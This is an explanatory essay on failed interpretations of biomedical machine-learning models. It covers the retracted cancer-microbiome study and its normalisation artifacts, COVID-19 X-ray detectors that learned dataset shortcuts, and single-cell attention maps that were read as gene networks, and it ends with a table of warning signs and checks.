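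#### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious of the models because many relied on microbes known only from oceans, plants or extreme environments (*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, 2023). One of their laboratories had developed Kraken, the program that Poore's team used to identify microbes, so they knew how it could go wrong. They examined the published counts and downloaded 1,255 of the original samples, from bladder, breast, and head and neck cancers.

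A sequencing machine produces millions of short sequences called reads. Poore's team discarded the reads that matched the human genome and compared the rest with about 60,000 microbial genomes. But the matching missed an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample. Many of the microbial genomes were unfinished drafts, and thousands of public drafts contain stray pieces of human DNA labelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so Kraken assigned leftover human reads to whichever bacterial genome contained a matching stray piece.

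In one bladder tumour, the original study counted 327,985 reads from *Streptococcus*. Gihawi and colleagues used a database of finished genomes, including the human genome, and found one read. Among the original study's bladder cancer counts of ten or more reads, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

#### How a zero can carry a label

TCGA's samples went through several sequencing centres with different equipment. Poore's team used a normalisation method called Voom-SNM to remove the resulting differences, and trained the models on the normalised values. Gihawi and colleagues found that the normalisation had also introduced new ones.

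The most striking example is *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. In the version of the data with the strictest filter against contamination, it was the most important feature for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland. Yet only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from the virus, and that sample was not an adrenal tumour. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value for the virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low, so a model could use this value to recognise 90% of the adrenal tumours.

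As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose that centre 1 sequenced all the adrenal tumours and nothing else, while centre 2 sequenced all the lung tumours. Neither kind of tumour contains the virus.

| Step | Adrenal tumour, centre 1 | Lung tumour, centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count the reads from the virus | 0 | 0 |
| Add 0.5, because zero has no logarithm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Count all microbial reads in the sample | 1 million | 4 million |
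| Calculate virus reads per million | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Take the base-2 logarithm | −1 | −3 |
| Subtract 1 from all of centre 1's values to correct for the centre | −2 | −3 |

If other samples from each centre have similar totals, a cut-off of −2.5 separates the two cancers perfectly. Nobody gave the program the cancer type, but it had the centre, which here identifies the cancer type. The correction in the last row applies the same shift to every microbe, which may suit most of them but leaves a gap for this one.

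TCGA has the same weakness. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data for ten cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina. Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly where the real normalisation went wrong, so the table shows one way it could have happened.

They also measured how much the models could learn from such values. They selected samples and microbes whose raw counts were all zero, so no model could have used those counts to tell the samples apart. Then they replaced the zeros with the normalised values and ran the original team's code on 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes. The new models detected a median of 94% of the tumours of each type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 new models did at least as well as the published ones.

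#### The reply

The original group defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, February 2024). It pointed out that the normalisation never used the cancer type. It also trained new models separately within each sequencing centre, so differences between centres couldn't help the models. These models did equally well on raw and normalised counts, and relied on similar microbes. The group found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in its database, and removing the affected microbes barely changed the results. It also applied its critics' method to 15,512 samples and could still tell the cancer types apart.

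The comparison within centres is the best of these arguments, and teams with similar data should copy it. But it doesn't rule out differences between hospitals. Sepich-Poore and colleagues acknowledge that cancer types were also unevenly spread across the hospitals that collected the samples. If one hospital supplied most of the kidney tumours, any bacteria from its operating theatre or reagents would appear in the raw counts too. In one of the new analyses, the models could tell cancer types apart but could not clearly tell lung tumours from normal lung tissue, a distinction that matters more for a diagnostic test.

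The group also shuffled the cancer labels and confirmed that accuracy fell. This is a standard control, but it can't detect the problem in the table. Shuffling breaks the links from cancer type to both centre and microbes, so accuracy will fall whichever link the model was using.

Two of the reply's co-authors, Austin and Korem (2025), later defended the altered zeros directly in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*. They simulated 100 samples, half of them "positive". Ten microbes appeared only in the positive samples, and an eleventh appeared in none. They then applied a common transformation that divides each value by a kind of average for the sample and takes the logarithm. It uses neither labels nor other samples, so it can't leak the labels into the data. The empty microbe still had a median of −9.80 in positive samples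 and −6.80 in negative ones, because the positive samples had a higher average. The same transformation reproduced the pattern for three of the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted, including the shrimp virus.

Austin and Korem are right that a pattern in values that were originally zero doesn't prove the label leaked in. They add that their work does not validate the original study. Salzberg, one of the critics, calls their argument a straw man in *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025) and stands by all the criticisms. Salzberg also notes that another of the highlighted microbes, which the models had linked to kidney cancer, lives only in a Siberian soda lake.

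The problem for interpretability is the same whoever is right about the leak. The normalised value for *Hepandensovirus* may reflect the sequencing centre or the other microbes in the sample, but it doesn't reflect the virus. An attribution method could correctly rank that value as the model's most important feature, and a biologist who then looked for the virus in adrenal tumours would still not find it.

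#### The retraction and its consequences

*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, after expert reviewers confirmed that the problems affected some of the findings and that the corresponding conclusions were "no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Knight still says the main conclusions are true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

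By then more than a dozen other studies had reused the data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a paper on predicting survival and drug response from tumour microbes because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method. Some links between microbes and cancer have held up. Zhu and colleagues report that HPV is still the most abundant microbe in cervical tumours when researchers use cleaner methods. A known link like this is a useful positive control, but finding it doesn't show that the other microbes a method detects are real, since the flawed method found HPV too.

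#### What would have caught it

The easiest check is to give a microbiologist the 20 most important microbes for each model, along with their usual habitats and raw counts. An odd habitat is only a reason to look closer, because a harmless relative may be mislabelled in the database. Gihawi and colleagues agree that implausible microbes alone were not a fatal flaw. But a shrimp virus ranked as important despite a raw count of zero in every adrenal tumour almost certainly reflects an error. Even if the list had looked sensible, the team could have trained a model on only the microbes whose raw counts were zero before normalisation, as Gihawi and colleagues did later.

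Sandrine Miller-Montgomery, a co-author who had spent almost two decades in industry, said the result seemed "too good to be true" and that the team tried several times to find a flaw in it (Ross, 2020, *Microbial DNA Could Be Key To Diagnosing Cancers*). When they failed, she suggested speeding up the patent application. The team also filtered the data for contamination. Its strictest filter discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data but left the shrimp virus in. A team can work hard on an error it expects, such as contamination from laboratory bacteria, and miss one that its own software introduces.

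### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported almost perfect accuracy. Few hospitals had shared X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so developers often took positive images from one collection and negative images from an older one. A network could then tell positive images from negative ones by learning which collection each came from.

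Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, three of the researchers who later audited the skin cancer classifiers, investigated COVID-19 detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They examined the approach used in published studies rather than a single failed collaboration, training detectors the same way and then testing them on images from other hospitals. The AUROC was about 0.99 on new images from the original collections but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere.

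The researchers used saliency maps and generated images and found that, besides the lungs, the detectors responded to the edges of the image, the patient's position and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Hospitals differ in all of these. A radiographer could have explained why, but only someone who knew how the collections were assembled could have pointed out that the differences correlated with the diagnosis.

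Testing at another hospital is a good way to find shortcuts, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warn that it isn't sufficient. Some shortcuts work in many places. For example, if staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients in bed, a network that recognises bedside X-rays may do well at a new hospital too. In their later skin cancer audit, DeGrave and colleagues also note that attempts to explain image models often overlook severe faults of this kind.

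The cheapest check here requires no model. The team counts how many positive and negative images came from each source:

| Source | COVID-19 | No COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection A | 400 | 0 |
| Collection B | 0 | 10,000 |

These numbers are invented, but with any table like this one, accuracy on held-out images can't show whether the network detects the disease or the collection an image came from. To fix this, the team needs sources that each contain images with and without the disease. If the table looks better than this one, the team can black out the lungs and train the network again. A high AUROC from the borders alone would show that the images contain a shortcut, though not that the original network used it.

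### Attention maps as gene networks

Single-cell models such as scGPT and Geneformer are transformers, so they calculate attention scores for every pair of genes, which determine how much the model draws on one gene when it processes the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that the teams behind both models presented attention-based maps of which genes control which as an important application, and that later studies used attention scores as a stand-in for gene regulation without testing them rigorously.

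A high attention score between two genes could also be explained by co-expression, which means that the genes tend to be active in the same cells. If a third gene switches both of them on, a model can use one gene's activity to predict the other's, so the attention score may be high even though turning one off would not affect the other.

Kendiukhov, a computer scientist at the University of Tübingen, tested the maps against experiments that turned down one gene at a time. If attention reflects regulation, the genes that score highest for a given gene should be the ones that change when a laboratory turns that gene down. The table shows how well several rankings identified the genes that changed, for 280 experiments in a leukaemia cell line (K562) and more than 1,100 in a retinal cell line (RPE1). The gene-level measures are each gene's average activity, its variance, and how often its reading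 is zero. These measures are the same whichever gene the laboratory turned down.

| Basis for the ranking | AUROC, leukaemia cells | AUROC, retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Ordinary correlation between genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Each gene's variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level measures | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| All three measures plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

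Attention predicted which genes would change after a disturbance with an AUROC of 0.704, but a single list of the most variable genes reached 0.881. The list does well in every experiment because some genes vary a lot and tend to change after almost any disturbance. It contains no information about which gene controls which, so attention's lower AUROC is not good evidence of regulation. Adding attention to the gene-level measures changed the AUROC by less than 0.001 in both types of cell.

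In the retinal cells, attention clearly beat correlation, so a team that had tested only those two might have announced that Geneformer had learned gene regulation. Attention seems to have done better because it was a closer proxy for the gene-level measures. In another set of 77 experiments, which turned genes up instead of down, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

Kendiukhov also tested whether this result depends on the parts of Geneformer that look most like a gene network. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their scores matched TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links, and switched off the top 50. The AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.701, a drop that could be due to chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The result depended little on the heads that most resembled a gene network, and these changes are all too small to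 conclude that the random heads mattered more.

The maps do contain some biological information. Attention in Geneformer's early layers partly reflects which proteins bind to each other, and attention in its late layers matches TRRUST with an AUROC of up to 0.75. It is unclear how much of this match gene activity explains. In one analysis, adjusting for activity removed about 76% of the above-chance match, but elsewhere the paper reports that 97% of it remained.

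Another weakness, which Kendiukhov acknowledges, is that the study includes no case in which the same procedure recovers well-established regulatory links, so the test may not be sensitive enough to detect them. Turning down one gene also causes indirect effects, which a map of direct links would not be expected to predict. The results concern only attention, so other parts of the models may contain more information about regulation. This is less likely for Geneformer, because in Kendiukhov's separate study of sparse autoencoders, the model's features responded to the right transcription factor in only a few cases.

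None of this justifies treating attention scores as regulatory links. Anyone who does so has to show that the scores predict which genes will change in an experiment better than variance does, and a biologist can calculate variance in minutes without the model. Suppose the attention map links a gene to 100 others, and 30 of them change in the experiment. If 50 of the 100 most variable genes also change, the laboratory would have done better choosing genes by variance.

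### Method, communication and incentive

In a failure of method, nobody ran the right check. In a failure of communication, someone knew a fact that would have exposed the problem, but the person doing the analysis never heard it. In a failure of incentive, people had reasons not to look very hard. A team can fix a failure of method by running the missing control. A new control won't help if nobody listens to the person who knows the data, or if everyone who could run it would lose by finding a problem.

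All three cases include a well-documented failure of method, but the role of communication is harder to establish. Zhu and colleagues blame the microbiome errors partly on a gap between fields. They say cancer researchers often don't appreciate how sparse microbial data are, and microbiologists may not know how collections like TCGA were put together. The first explanation fits this project badly because Knight's laboratory specialises in microbes. The second fits better because the damaging fact was which centre had sequenced which cancer. Nothing published shows whether anyone on the team knew this and failed to mention it, or whether a microbiologist ever saw the list of top microbes.

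In the X-ray case, people probably lost information when they pooled the images. A hospital's staff know which machine they use for which patients, but a developer who downloads a folder of images does not. The trouble with the attention maps may have started with the word "edge", which computer scientists use for any link between two items in a network. A biologist who sees an edge between two genes in a "gene regulatory network" will assume that one controls the other.

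The suicide-risk project at GGzE had a different problem. Its model met its accuracy target, but the team learned late that the clinicians wanted reasons for its predictions, which no statistical control would have revealed.

Incentives are the hardest to judge from outside. Knight and Poore had applied for patents, and with Miller-Montgomery they had founded a company, Micronoma, to develop the test. Buschman reports these interests openly, and there is no evidence that they changed the analysis. But at least one of the people who tried to break the result later had a financial stake in it. The developers of a foundation model also gain more from finding a gene network than from finding that variance works better. It is better to have an outsider who would enjoy proving the team wrong try to break the result, before the team applies for a patent or issues a press release.

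### Failures that nobody publishes

We know about these cases because each was first published as a success and outsiders could re-examine it. TCGA's data, the X-ray collections and Geneformer are all available to other researchers. If a hospital trains a model on private records and misinterprets the model, nobody outside the hospital can repeat the analysis.

Collaborations that end without a result appear even less often in the literature, since there is usually no paper to retract. The researcher who waited a year and a half for a hospital contact to answer emails is on record only because Majumdar and colleagues were conducting interviews. Other projects may have stopped because the biologist didn't believe the features, the laboratory had no money for the experiment, or the student who understood the model graduated.

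Readers see BPNet and the new antibiotics but not the similar projects that found nothing, so nobody can calculate how often such collaborations succeed. Published failures also overrepresent errors of method, because a critic with the data can find a bad normalisation step years later but can't see what the collaborators failed to discuss. Poor communication may therefore be a more common cause of failure than the three cases suggest.

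A team that abandons a project could publish two pages on what it tried, what the domain partner wanted and why the work stopped. A decision log would supply most of the text. The account would be most useful if the partner wrote half of it, since the existing interviews come mostly from AI researchers.

### Warning signs

The checks below draw on these cases and the projects described earlier. Nobody has measured how many errors they would catch together. Most of the checks take less than a day, so it makes sense to run them before a laboratory orders materials.

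| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| **Method** | | |
| A top feature makes no biological sense | Mislabelled reference data, or an artifact of processing | Look up its raw values, and compare the original reads or images with another reference |
| A feature is almost always zero before normalisation but predicts well afterwards | The new values reflect the laboratory or the rest of the sample | Train a model on only the features that were empty in the raw data |
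| Accuracy is nearly perfect on a problem that experts find hard | The label goes with a hospital, scanner or sequencing centre | Count the labels from each source, then train and test within sources that have both |
| Accuracy falls sharply at another hospital | A shortcut, or a different mix of patients | Hide the part of the image that shows the disease, and see whether a newly trained model still works |
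| A model's scores match a database of known links | The scores reflect how active or variable each gene is | See whether the scores improve a prediction that already uses average activity and variance |
| **Communication** | | |
| The analyst can't say who collected the samples, or where | The details disappeared when someone pooled the data | Trace ten samples back to their source with someone who worked there |
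| The domain partner first sees the results as a finished figure | Nobody asked for the partner's opinion of the raw list | Show the partner the top 20 features, unedited, before anyone writes them up |
| Partners agree on a word such as "network" or "edge" but plan different next steps | The word has a different meaning in each field | Ask each partner which experimental result would prove the claim wrong |
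| **Incentive** | | |
| Everyone who has tried to break the result would profit from it | Nobody has a reason to keep looking | Give the data and code to an outside group before filing a patent or announcing the result |
| Several follow-up studies agree, but all started from the same processed file | Each team saved time by trusting the last one | Repeat one of the studies from the raw data |
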